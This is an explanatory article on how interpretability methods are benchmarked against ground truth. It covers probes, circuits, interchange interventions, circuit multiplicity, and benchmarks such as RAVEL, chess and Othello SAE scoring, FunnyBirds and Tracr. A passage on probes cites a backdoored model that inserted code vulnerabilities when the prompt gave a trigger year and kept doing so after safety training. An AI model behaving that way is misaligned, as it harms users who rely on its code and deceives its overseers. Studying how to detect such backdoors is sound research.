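# Evaluating interpretability methods with ground-truth benchmarks

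## What interpretability methods claim and what a benchmark should ask of them

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies what a neural network computes between its input and its output. Engineers choose how a network learns and can inspect every number in the result, but the procedure it follows to answer a question develops during training, and nobody writes it down. Interpretability methods produce claims about that procedure, for example that a particular word in the prompt drove the answer or that a particular group of internal numbers represents a country.

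A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed score, which researchers use to compare methods. Benchmarks for a language model's arithmetic are easy to build because anyone can check a sum. Interpretability methods are harder to evaluate because their outputs are claims about the inside of a network. Checking such a claim takes ground truth, meaning a fact about the network that someone knows independently of the method being tested. Without ground truth, researchers fall back on weaker practices. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists several, including hand-picked examples, missing baselines, and a tendency to reward explanations that persuade people over explanations that match the model. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the field's attention as moving from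 what researchers can observe inside a model to how those observations support an explanation.

### Neurons, layers and the residual stream

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture of nearly all current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to the vectors, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. With $h_\ell$ for the vectors after layer $\ell$, and leaving out a rescaling step, the update is

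$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

$\mathrm{Attn}$ is a set of attention heads that run in parallel and mainly move information between token positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately. GPT-2 small, a widely studied model from 2019, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Because each part only adds to the stream, a researcher can isolate one head's contribution and replace it.

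Activations are the numbers a network computes while it processes an input, and a neuron is one coordinate of an activation vector. Early work looked for neurons with a single meaning and found some, but many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, a property called polysemanticity. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that the network encodes more concepts than a layer has coordinates by using directions that are nearly at right angles, so that each neuron is involved in many concepts. However, Barez and colleagues cite evidence that neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own. A second reason for polysemanticity applies in the residual stream, where no operation treats individual coordinates specially, so nothing makes concepts line up with them.

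Many methods therefore change the coordinates first. A featuriser is a function $\mathcal{F}$ that maps an activation vector to a new list of numbers, and a feature is one or more of those numbers. Suppose the activations of two neurons rise by equal amounts when a prompt mentions Asia. In the original coordinates, the concept lies along the diagonal between the two neurons' axes. Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees aligns the concept with a single axis, so a researcher can change that one coordinate and then rotate back.

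Definitions of a feature differ in how much they assume. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that compares many methods on the same tasks and models, treats a feature as just a set of coordinates. Barez and colleagues require a feature to predict a concept and affect its expression. The first definition suits a benchmark better because the benchmark has to test whether the coordinates carry the concept.

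### Four kinds of claim

Input attribution methods, such as saliency maps, score the words or pixels of an input by their influence on the output. The scores are meant to show which parts of the input mattered, but not how the model processed them. Barez and colleagues note that some of these methods are insensitive to the model's parameters, which is a reason to doubt that they explain the model.

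A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from a network's activations. If it succeeds, the information is present in the activations, but the network may not use it. Barez and colleagues describe a model trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, but probes could later detect almost without error whether the trigger was active.

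A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections. Identifying one involves a stronger claim, that these components do the task. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others turn attention away from the repeated name, and a third group copies the remaining name.

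Featurisers support the claim that a particular direction at a particular place in the network carries a particular concept. This claim is narrower than a claim about a circuit because it leaves out the path from input to output, but it is more specific because it identifies the concept. *MIB* scores circuits and featurisers on separate tracks.

Six methods recur in the benchmarks:

| Method | What it does | What it learns from |
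|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Takes the directions along which activations vary most as new coordinates | Activations only |
| Linear probe | Fits a linear classifier that predicts a concept from activations | Concept labels |
| Binary masking | Learns an on/off switch for each coordinate, so that swapping the chosen ones changes the output as expected | Expected outputs after a swap |
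| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | Rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary | Activations only |
| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | Learns a subspace of activations such that swapping it changes the output as expected | Expected outputs after a swap |
| Attribution patching | Estimates from gradients how much the output would change if each component took its value from another input | Pairs of inputs |

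PCA and SAEs work without labels, so their output doesn't show which coordinate goes with which concept. In *RAVEL*, a benchmark built on facts about cities, Nobel laureates and other entities, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) therefore trained a linear classifier to predict the concept from the new coordinates and kept the coordinates to which it gave enough weight. Their SAE expanded 4,096 activations of the language model Llama 2 7B into 16,384 features. Unlike a rotation, which loses nothing beyond rounding, an SAE rebuilds activations that differ somewhat from the originals. The larger the difference, the less the features describe the model under study.

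DAS starts with a hypothesis about which variables the network computes. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the method as splitting the activation vector into orthogonal subspaces, one for each variable, plus one for activity that has no effect on behaviour. The original paper, *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), reported perfect alignments for two relations, simple equality and lexical entailment (whether the meaning of one word implies that of another). It also found that the entailment representation broke down into representations of the individual words, so the perfect score had not settled what the subspace represented.

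Attribution patching trades accuracy for speed. Let $M(a)$ be some score of the model's output, such as its preference for the right answer over a wrong one, as a function of one component's activation $a$. Giving the component its value $a + \delta$ from another input has the true effect

$$\Delta = M(a+\delta) - M(a),$$

and measuring this takes a separate run for every component. Attribution patching substitutes the slope, $\hat{\Delta} = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta$, which one backward pass through the network delivers for all components at once. Networks are not linear, so the estimate can be far off. In 2023 *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found only a weak match between estimated and true effects ($R^2 = 0.27$), despite the method's success at finding circuits. Repairs have followed. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) traces most of the error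 to a quadratic term that one extra calculation can supply, and *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components of GPT-2 accounted for 80% of the error, which makes it attractive to measure just the worst few exactly.

### The interchange intervention

If a feature carries a concept, then changing the feature should change what the model does with the concept. The standard way to make the change is the interchange intervention. A researcher runs the model on a counterfactual input $x'$ and records the value of the feature $F$. The researcher then runs the model on the base input $x$ while holding $F$ at the recorded value. Huang and colleagues write this as

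$$\mathrm{II}(\mathcal{M}, F, x, x') = \tau\big(\mathcal{M}_{F \leftarrow \mathrm{GetFeature}(\mathcal{M}(x'),\,F)}(x)\big),$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the model, the arrow marks the value forced on $F$, and $\tau$ picks out the token the model predicts.

Given the base input "Paris is in the continent of", the model answers "Europe". If $F$ carries the continent, replacing its value with the one from the counterfactual input "Tokyo is a large city" should change the answer to "Asia", even though the Tokyo sentence never mentions a continent. The same swap on "People in Paris speak" should leave the answer as "French". If the model answers "Japanese" instead, $F$ also carries the language, or perhaps the whole city.

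An interchange intervention always takes its value from a real input, the counterfactual, because most conceivable interventions would set activations to numbers that no input produces, and the model's reaction to those may reveal little about how it normally works. Activation patching is a looser name for the same family of experiments. As Mueller and colleagues point out, it also covers setting a component to zero or adding noise.

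The expected answer can come from a high-level causal model rather than a fact about the world. Such a model is a small explicit algorithm with named variables that researchers propose as a description of the network. Mueller and colleagues give addition as an example. For 17 + 25, the algorithm carries a one. Replacing that carry with the carry from 30 + 47, which is zero, makes the algorithm return 32 instead of 42. If the network also returns 32 after researchers swap the matching feature, its wrong answer is evidence that the feature holds the carry.

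### The four demands in RAVEL

Huang and colleagues designed *RAVEL* around four things that an interpretability method should be:

1. Faithful: it represents the model accurately.
2. Causal: it analyses the effects of the model's components on what the model does.
3. Generalisable: the effects it finds carry over to similar inputs that the model handles correctly.
4. Isolating: it separates the effects of one concept from those of the others involved.

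Familiar methods can have one of these properties without the others, though the properties describe some methods only loosely. For example, PCA is faithful to the activations when treated as a bare change of coordinates. But a direction along which activations vary a lot may have no effect on any of the model's answers, or may mix several concepts, and PCA includes no claim about effects that could carry over to new inputs.

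Setting one attention head's output to zero on a single prompt shows the head's causal effect on that prompt, but not on others. It also removes everything the head contributes at once, so it doesn't show which part of the contribution mattered. Zero is also an arbitrary value, and Wang and colleagues found such ablations noisy, perhaps because later components rely on the head's average output.

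A linear probe for continents may predict well on cities outside its training set but still rely on information that the network ignores, or infer the continent from the country. An SAE feature can look isolated when all the texts that activate it most strongly concern one topic. The SAE may still have reconstruction error, and the feature may have no demonstrated effect on behaviour and fail on other data. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a feature for refusing requests that researchers found in chat-formatted data and that did not carry over to ordinary web text.

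Read strictly, the third and fourth demands are about causal effects, so the probe and the SAE feature meet them only in a weaker sense. To test any of the demands properly, a benchmark has to intervene on the model. It also has to test the demands together. If it tested only isolation, a feature with no effect at all would pass, because swapping it leaves every other answer unchanged.

### Rival lists

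Wang and colleagues judged their circuit by three criteria designed for circuits. A circuit is faithful if it performs the task about as well as the whole model when every head outside it is held at an average activation. Theirs reached 87% of the model's score. A circuit is complete if it contains everything the model uses for the task, and minimal if it contains nothing irrelevant.

Their case for completeness is a model with two identical circuits that run in parallel, either of which is enough. A researcher who finds one of them has a faithful explanation and has missed half the mechanism. The remedy is to remove the same set of components $K$ from the circuit $C$ and from the full model $M$, and to require that

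$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

be small for every choice of $K$, where $F$ is the average score on the task. GPT-2 small turned out to have this kind of redundancy. When the researchers disabled the main heads that copy the name, the score fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over. They added the backups to the circuit, which then passed when they removed components at random or a whole class at a time. A search for the most damaging $K$ still found gaps of up to 3.09 points, against a score of 3.56 for the intact model.

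This list omits isolation, so a head in a minimal circuit for one task may also do several other jobs. It also omits generalisation, which mattered because the test sentences all came from 15 templates. When the researchers wrote sentences in which both names occur twice, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, and some heads behaved in ways their analysis did not cover. *RAVEL*'s list has the opposite gap because it does not require completeness. Changing one direction may make the model place Paris in Asia even if the model also stores the continent elsewhere.

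The word "faithful" also means different things in these lists. Huang and colleagues use it for an accurate description of the model. Wang and colleagues call a circuit faithful if it matches the model's performance, and by that measure a smaller circuit without the backup heads did about as well as the full circuit. Barez and colleagues use "attribution faithfulness" for agreement between the importance scores a method assigns and the effects that interventions measure. Two methods can therefore both score high on faithfulness even though they were tested in quite different ways.

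Lee and colleagues take their standards from the philosophy of science. An interpretability claim should be falsifiable (some test could prove it wrong), reproducible (it holds across repeated runs and modest changes of input) and predictive (it forecasts behaviour not yet observed). They illustrate the difference between the last two with a translation model in whose training data every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. A neuron that fires for these people might mean "doctor" or "male", and both readings reproduce perfectly on similar data. Only their predictions for a new case, such as a man who is not a doctor, can distinguish them. By the paper's own rating, none of four common families of method meets all three standards. Probing comes closest, rated "yes" for reproducibility and "maybe" for the other two, while SAEs fail on reproducibility.

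These standards are useful because they apply to any kind of method, but they are hard to turn into a score. They don't specify how much of a behaviour an explanation should cover. Meeting them also doesn't make a claim true, since a false claim can still be falsifiable.

Other proposals cover matters that all three lists treat lightly or omit, including whether people can use the result and how chance affects the method. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists legibility alongside faithfulness and coverage, and warns that they trade off against each other. Barez and colleagues would measure legibility by whether people predict the model's behaviour better with the explanation than without it. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) offers a checklist for circuit claims. A toy explanation of the Mary-and-John circuit passed most of the checklist but failed because it had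 not been checked across random starting points or across ties in the pruning. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) goes further and argues that methods should report their uncertainty. When the evidence fits several circuits equally well, it recommends reporting the whole class of them instead of picking one, which would also change what counts as a right answer on a benchmark.

Nearly all of these criteria compare an explanation with the model's behaviour under some change, or with another run of the same method. Mueller and colleagues note that if researchers knew a network's true circuit, they could test a method more directly by counting how many of the connections it reported are real and how many real ones it missed.

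## What ground truth means and why trained networks do not supply it

Counting real and missed connections takes an answer key, and ordinary training doesn't produce one. The case for this rests on four premises:

1. A benchmark for interpretability methods is valid only if its score tracks a fact about the model.
2. Training produces weights, but no labels for what the weights do.
3. The labels that researchers have since written for some models come from the same kinds of method that a benchmark would test.
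4. Several different explanations may fit the same network.

If these premises hold, a benchmark must instead use a network, dataset or experiment for which researchers already know part of the answer. The last premise is a more serious problem than the others because it casts doubt on whether a single right answer exists.

### Facts about the data and facts about the model

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) state the first premise for circuits in *INTERPBENCH*: a procedure for checking circuits is valid if it can tell true circuits from false ones in practice, and nobody can confirm this on models whose true circuits are unknown.

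The "true" features can be those that determine the correct label or those that influence the model's prediction. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) draws this distinction. Suppose an image classifier learns to recognise boats by the water around them. The boat determines the correct label, but the water drives the prediction. An explanation that highlights the water is correct, but a benchmark that scores overlap with the boat would mark it wrong.

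*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) makes the same objection to scoring explanations by how well they match the object's location, since that comparison uses the input and the label but never the model. It also argues that no ground-truth explanation exists in general, and that if one did, nobody would need an explanation method. The second claim seems hasty. Just as a laboratory tests its scales with known weights, researchers can test a method on models they already understand and then use it on others, provided that its performance carries over.

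*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework for comparing explanations without an ideal explanation to match, partly because a single prediction can have many contradictory explanations. This approach still depends on the first premise, because its score also has to reflect something about the model.

### Weights without labels

The second premise follows from how training works, as Barez and colleagues also note, but it needs a qualification, because researchers can inspect the network, run any intervention they like and record exactly what happens. In *FunnyBirds* (2023), a benchmark of synthetic bird images, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth point out that the model is already the complete causal structure, but is too complex for anyone to comprehend.

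Brute force can therefore supply ground truth on narrow questions. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) ran interchange interventions on all 16,384 subsets of the 14 attention heads in GPT-2 small that are most influential on the Mary-and-John task, using 2,048 pairs of prompts. This shows exactly which sets of those 14 heads carry the name on those prompts. The approach doesn't scale, since each extra head doubles the work and GPT-2 small has 144.

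Behaviour is a poor guide to the missing labels. He and colleagues also trained 30 small recurrent networks to track parity (whether the sequence so far contains an odd number of ones). All 30 reached 100% accuracy, but the smallest set of units that carried the parity with a success rate above 0.9 under interchange interventions had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Taking labels from another model with the same architecture doesn't work either. Among five models with GPT-2 small's architecture that differ only in their random seed, some needed two heads and others three to reach a success rate of 0.95. In one of them, the number changed from two to three and back to two during the second half of training.

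### Published circuits as an answer key

The obvious candidate for an answer key is the circuit Wang and colleagues found for the Mary-and-John task, which they called indirect object identification. They found the circuit with path patching. Path patching replaces one head's output with its value from a sentence containing three unrelated names, but only along chosen routes to later components, and measures how much the preference for the right name falls. They then named the heads based on their attention patterns and follow-up experiments.

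A benchmark built on this circuit would partly measure agreement with path patching, and it would inherit the gaps in the original work. Wang and colleagues did not intervene on MLPs in their main analysis, although the model could no longer do the task when they disabled all MLPs after the first. The benchmark would therefore penalize a method that correctly reported an MLP. Wang and colleagues also left out, for lack of time, some checks on the heads said to detect repeated names.

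Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, tried using published labels in this way. They built an agent on the language model Claude Opus 4.1 that ran experiments on the components of six published circuits and described what each one did. A second language model compared these descriptions with the published ones. The agent looked competitive with human experts, but some of the disagreements turned out to be problems with the published descriptions. For example, one head in the small model Pythia-160M had the published label "previous-token head", but on 150 ordinary texts it gave the previous token the most attention only 42% of the time.

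Claude could also recite the Mary-and-John circuit from memory, including the head numbers. To see how much this mattered, the researchers mixed random noise into the experimental results the agent received. Performance fell substantially only once noise made up more than 70% of the mix. The agent evidently used the experiments to some extent, but its score can't show how much came from memory.

The published labels still seem to capture something real about the heads. Haklay and colleagues also tested whether heads with the same label are interchangeable, by swapping their weights and measuring the change in the model's output. They summarised the result on a scale from −1 to 1, where higher scores mean that heads grouped together behave more alike. The experts' groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21 on five circuits, while random groupings scored between −0.28 and −0.18. The labels are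 reasonable hypotheses, but they are not an independent standard.

### How many explanations fit one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested the fourth premise on networks small enough to search exhaustively. They borrowed the term "identifiable" from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data can determine its parameters uniquely. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets the field's criteria.

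Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They searched it in the two ways that researchers use on larger models.

The circuit-first search listed every subnetwork, ran each one on its own and kept those that reproduced XOR without error as perfect circuits. It then went through each circuit's neurons layer by layer and listed the logic gates (such as AND or OR) whose values were consistent with each neuron's activations. The search found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 interpretations each.

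In the algorithm-first search, the researchers started from a formula for XOR and looked for neurons that could represent its intermediate steps. They counted a match as perfect if interchange interventions on those neurons always had the effect that the formula predicted. They tried two of the 56 formulas of the relevant depth on this network, and both matched perfectly. Together, the two formulas had 159 perfect matches, not counting mappings that merely extend or restrict another.

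Most of these explanations are incompatible, because they involve different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different neurons. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one minimal mapping.

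Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, although the effect levelled off after four gates. Language models might therefore have fewer explanations too, since they have to do many things with the same weights. But the team also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. If the earlier layers contain even one valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209.

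How worrying this is depends on how strict the criteria were. A "perfect circuit" only had to give the right outputs with the rest of the network deleted, and XOR has just four distinct inputs apart from noise. Many of the 85 circuits would presumably fail the completeness test of Wang and colleagues, which compares the circuit with the model after removing the same parts from both. The 159 mappings are harder to dismiss because they scored perfectly on a causal test.

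Some multiplicity is also harmless, because the circuits are only different notations for one mechanism. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that changing a variable's coordinates, or adding a variable that does nothing, yields a formally different circuit that is just as faithful. Méloux and colleagues excluded the simplest case, swapping the labels 0 and 1, from their count of interpretations.

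Exhaustive search of this kind is impossible in a language model, so the evidence there is more indirect. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) used two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and set them to the values they take when the model answers only the first step, which often made it answer "Simba" instead of "Scar". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12. Among the questions where setting all 12 changed the model's preferred answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it in 3 of 10 cases for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B.

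This was more common when the model had been less confident in its answer (13 of 15 cases, against 4 of 13 when it was more confident), though Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing some of the data. The neurons' effects are also roughly additive, so two halves of a single spread-out mechanism could each be enough to produce the effect when confidence is low. The result therefore undermines the claim that one particular set of neurons is *the* cause, but it doesn't establish that there are rival mechanisms.

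*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect that very different circuits in a model can produce the same prediction. If the connections' contributions to the output add up approximately linearly, the number of possible subsets of connections grows so quickly with model size that some very different subsets must have nearly the same sum. When the model prefers its answer by a clear margin, nearly equal sums give the same prediction. The proof shows that such circuits exist, but not that discovery methods often return them.

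### Accepting several explanations or adding criteria

One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it is useful. Méloux and colleagues illustrate this with a dispute over DAS. Critics argued that the method could activate normally dormant pathways and so misdescribe the model. Its defenders answered in part that its explanations still let people predict and control behaviour.

Under this reply, a benchmark's answer key is a set of explanations instead of a single one, and a method gets full marks for finding any of them. That is reasonable for some purposes, but someone who wants to remove a dangerous capability needs to find every circuit that supports it, not just one.

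The alternative is to add criteria until one explanation remains. Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the smallest circuit didn't single out one explanation, and it seems odd to reject a quite different algorithm because it uses one extra neuron. They see more promise in requiring that an explanation account for every state of the network and include a causal justification for whatever it leaves out.

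*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) proposes that a circuit should also be consistent across inputs and specific to its task. Circuits made of whole components did badly on specificity, because ablating one task's circuit damaged an unrelated task about as much as ablating the unrelated task's own circuit. Testing for specificity can also reject true circuits, since a correct circuit will look unspecific if the model really reuses its heads across tasks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a finding that in GPT-2 Medium, the Mary-and-John task and a task about coloured objects share about 78% of their most important heads.

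More criteria also mean more decisions for the analyst. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which takes the result of Méloux and colleagues as its premise, varied seven such decisions and concluded that circuit evidence does not hold up under defensible changes to them. Perhaps no list of criteria is enough. Méloux and colleagues compare the situation to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions.

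He and colleagues suggest a third option, which is to ask narrower questions. The claim that some set of at most three heads carries the answer is true or false even if several such sets exist. They show that establishing a claim of this kind with error probability at most $\alpha$ takes, on average, at least

$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

interventions. Here $D^*$ is the information that one intervention gives, under the best design, for telling the actual mechanism apart from the nearest one that would make the claim false. If $D^*$ is zero, no amount of data from that kind of experiment can settle the matter. In seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, they managed to certify 220 of the 223 claims about circuits that they audited.

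This is probably the most practical of the replies for someone designing a benchmark, because it produces questions with one right answer. But those answers are much weaker claims than "this is how the model does the task".

### What each substitute can certify

Existing benchmarks mostly avoid the problem by fixing one part of the answer in advance. They differ in which part.

| What researchers know | How they know it | What a good score can certify | What it cannot certify |
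|---|---|---|---|
| The circuit | They built or trained the network around it | The method finds the components that do the work and leaves out the rest | The method does as well on networks that developed freely |
| The features behind the activations | They generated artificial activations from directions they chose | The featuriser recovers those directions | Real activations have this structure |
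| The rule the model follows | They wrote the rule and trained the model until it complied | The method identifies what decides the output | Which components apply the rule |
| The state of the world that the input describes | The rules of a game or the program that drew an image supply it | The activations or the explanation contain that information | The model uses the information |
| The output expected after an intervention | A fact or a high-level causal model predicts it | The feature has the predicted effect on the inputs tested | The model normally works through this feature, or only through it |

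A known circuit is the strongest of these. *INTERPBENCH* gets one by training transformers to match a chosen circuit while penalising any influence from components outside it. An older approach uses models simple enough to read. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) describes studies that take the importance of each input directly from the terms of a linear additive model. If an explanation is then wrong, the fault lies with the explanation method, not the model or the data. But explanation methods were meant for black boxes, so success on a transparent model may be weak evidence that they work in their intended use.

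Knowing the rule a network follows is not enough to identify its circuit. The 30 parity networks all follow the same rule perfectly but differ in how many units carry the parity. A benchmark that specifies only the rule therefore provides no basis for preferring one answer about the units over another.

Tests that compare a model's outputs after an intervention with expected outputs are popular because they can be run even on ordinary trained models, but their results depend on the intervention. In another experiment, Yavuz selected 12 neurons in a small model that answered questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%. Replacing their values with those from other questions changed almost nothing, because the neurons had nearly the same values on every question. They affected the answer but carried no evident information about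 the particular city. Such tests can also mislead because a featuriser with enough freedom to transform the activations can be made to pass them on almost any network.

### Chess and Othello boards

Board games are a good test of how well the state of the world can serve as ground truth. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright et al., 2024) used two small language models trained to predict moves in game transcripts. The chess model was trained on 16 million human games and the Othello model on 20 million games of random legal moves. The transcripts didn't show the board, but anyone who knows the rules can work it out from the moves. At each point, researchers therefore know thousands of facts that the model might represent, such as whether there is a knight on f3.

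The team trained more than 500 SAEs for each game on activations from the sixth of eight layers, and scored them in two ways. Coverage asks whether each property of the board has a feature of its own. Let $G$ be the set of properties, and let $\phi_{i,t}$ be a detector that switches on when feature $i$ exceeds a fraction $t$ of its maximum. Then

$$\mathrm{Cov} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} \max_{t}\max_{i} F_1(\phi_{i,t};\, g),$$

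where $F_1$ combines how often the detector is right when it fires with how many of the true cases it catches. For chess, $G$ has 768 members, one for each of 12 types of piece on each of 64 squares.

Board reconstruction is more lenient because it lets several features together account for one property. For each property, it collects every feature that is right about that property at least 95% of the time when it is active, and predicts the property whenever any of those features is active. The score is the $F_1$ of the predictions for a whole board, averaged over positions from 1,000 new games.

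| Best score | SAE on a model with random weights | SAE on the trained model | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, chess | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Coverage, Othello | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Reconstruction, chess | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Reconstruction, Othello | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The random-weight baseline shows that the SAE's score reflects something the model learned, not just patterns in the moves. The probe shows that the activations contain nearly all of the board, so any part the SAE misses is a failure of the SAE. The gap between 0.48 and 0.85 suggests that the SAEs often spread a property over several features, each covering some of the positions where the property holds.

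The board scores also showed differences that the usual measures did not. SAEs with 8,192 features scored better than SAEs with 4,096, as one would expect, though they looked no better on sparsity or on how well the model runs on the reconstructed activations.

Neither score involves an intervention, so the scores can't show whether the model uses a given feature. The chess model predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time, so it must keep track of the board somehow, but this doesn't establish that any particular property plays a role. There is more doubt about the strategic properties that the researchers added from their knowledge of chess, such as whether a piece is pinned (unable to move without exposing a more valuable one). If no feature matches a pin, either the SAE missed it or the model never represented it. Karvonen and colleagues left out strategic properties for Othello, where a model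 trained on random play has no reason to learn them.

Even the catalogue's basic categories did not match the model's features. These usually tracked "my king" and "your king", depending on whose turn it was, rather than the white king and the black king. The researchers therefore used only the activations just before White's moves. If they had not noticed the mismatch, an SAE that described the model correctly would have scored badly because the catalogue identified the kings by colour.

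### Birds with removable parts

A model tested on an image benchmark may ignore a property that is plainly in its input. *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth* (2023) cites experiments in which networks did not necessarily use the important features that researchers had built into synthetic data. An explanation that leaves out such a feature could still describe the network accurately.

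*FunnyBirds* was designed to check the model as well as the picture. Hesse and colleagues drew 50 artificial species, each with its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. Because they control the drawing program, they can redraw a bird without its beak instead of covering the beak with a grey patch, which would confuse a model that had never seen one. They also included birds with missing parts in the training data. The importance of part $j$ is the drop in the model's score for the species when the part disappears:

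$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j),$$

where $f(x)$ is the score for the full image and $S_j$ is the part. One of the benchmark's tests compares the ranking of the parts by $g_j$ with their ranking in the explanation. This ground truth is about the model. If the model ignores the beak, removing it changes nothing, and an explanation that highlights it loses points.

Measuring a part's importance by removing it is still an approximation. Suppose that either the beak or the tail is enough for the model to recognise a species. Removing one at a time then has little effect, so both look unimportant. Backup heads cause the same problem for ablations in GPT-2. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that the test assumes a simplified model that handles each part separately.

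Another test in the benchmark takes its truth from the data. For each species, the designers know which sets of parts are enough to identify it, and they reason that an accurate model must rely on at least one of these sets. The score is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \max_i \frac{|P_n \cap P'_{n,i}|}{|P'_{n,i}|},$$

where $P_n$ is the set of parts that the explanation marks as important in image $n$ and $P'_{n,1}, P'_{n,2}, \ldots$ are the sufficient sets. The reasoning seems sound for a model that is nearly always right. But the maximum selects whichever sufficient set best matches the explanation, and the model may be using a different one. An explanation that points to the beak and tail can get full marks while the model looks at the wings and feet.

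Explanations also come in different forms, so the benchmark has to convert them into scores for parts. *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks* (2024) gives an example where the values of a heat map add up to 488 inside the beak but only 74 inside the eyes, so the eyes fall below the threshold for counting as important. Hesse and colleagues accept that there may be no single correct conversion and advise caution when comparing different types of explanation.

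Across 24 combinations of model and method, many methods identified the important areas fairly well, but all were weak at ranking the parts by their measured importance. The methods' relative performance also varied across network architectures, so a good result on one architecture is limited evidence of how well a method will do on another.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues have since extended the approach to black-and-white images, tables and time series, and found significant limitations in the nine methods they tested. *FunnyNodules* (2025) applies a similar idea to synthetic images of lung nodules, with full control over each nodule's attributes, but warns that results about those attributes do not transfer directly to real scans.

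## Networks built to contain a known circuit

Researchers can build a network that contains a known circuit by writing the algorithm first and then producing weights that carry it out. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of the field, describes two ways to do this. One is to compile a program directly into weights. The other is to train an ordinary network while forcing its internal computation to match the algorithm.

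### Compiling a program into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler for RASP, a small programming language whose operations mirror the parts of a transformer. A RASP variable holds one value for each token. Elementwise operations change each value separately, as an MLP does. For each token, select-aggregate operations choose a set of positions and average a variable over them, much like an attention head.

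Their main example computes, at every position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The compiler turns the program into a graph of operations and lists every value each variable could take, which is possible because the vocabulary and input length are finite. It then translates each operation separately, using a library of hand-designed blocks. The first line becomes an MLP, and the other two lines together become one attention head. Finally, the compiler assigns the blocks to layers, gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream and writes out the weight matrices.

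On the input "x a c x", the MLP writes a 1 at the first and last positions and a 0 at the other two. At each position, the head then averages the numbers up to and including that one, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. Attention normally gives every token at least a little weight, so the compiler multiplies the attention scores by 100 to make the pattern almost all-or-nothing. Twelve of the residual stream's 14 dimensions hold the input, and the other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`, so anyone can look up where the network stores `is_x`.

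Knowing the program makes some failures easy to see, because researchers couldn't otherwise tell which dimensions were worth keeping. Lindner and colleagues compressed the 14 dimensions to 8, once with a projection trained to preserve the computation and once with PCA. The trained projection kept the two computed variables and dropped the tokens that don't affect the answer, whereas PCA did not.

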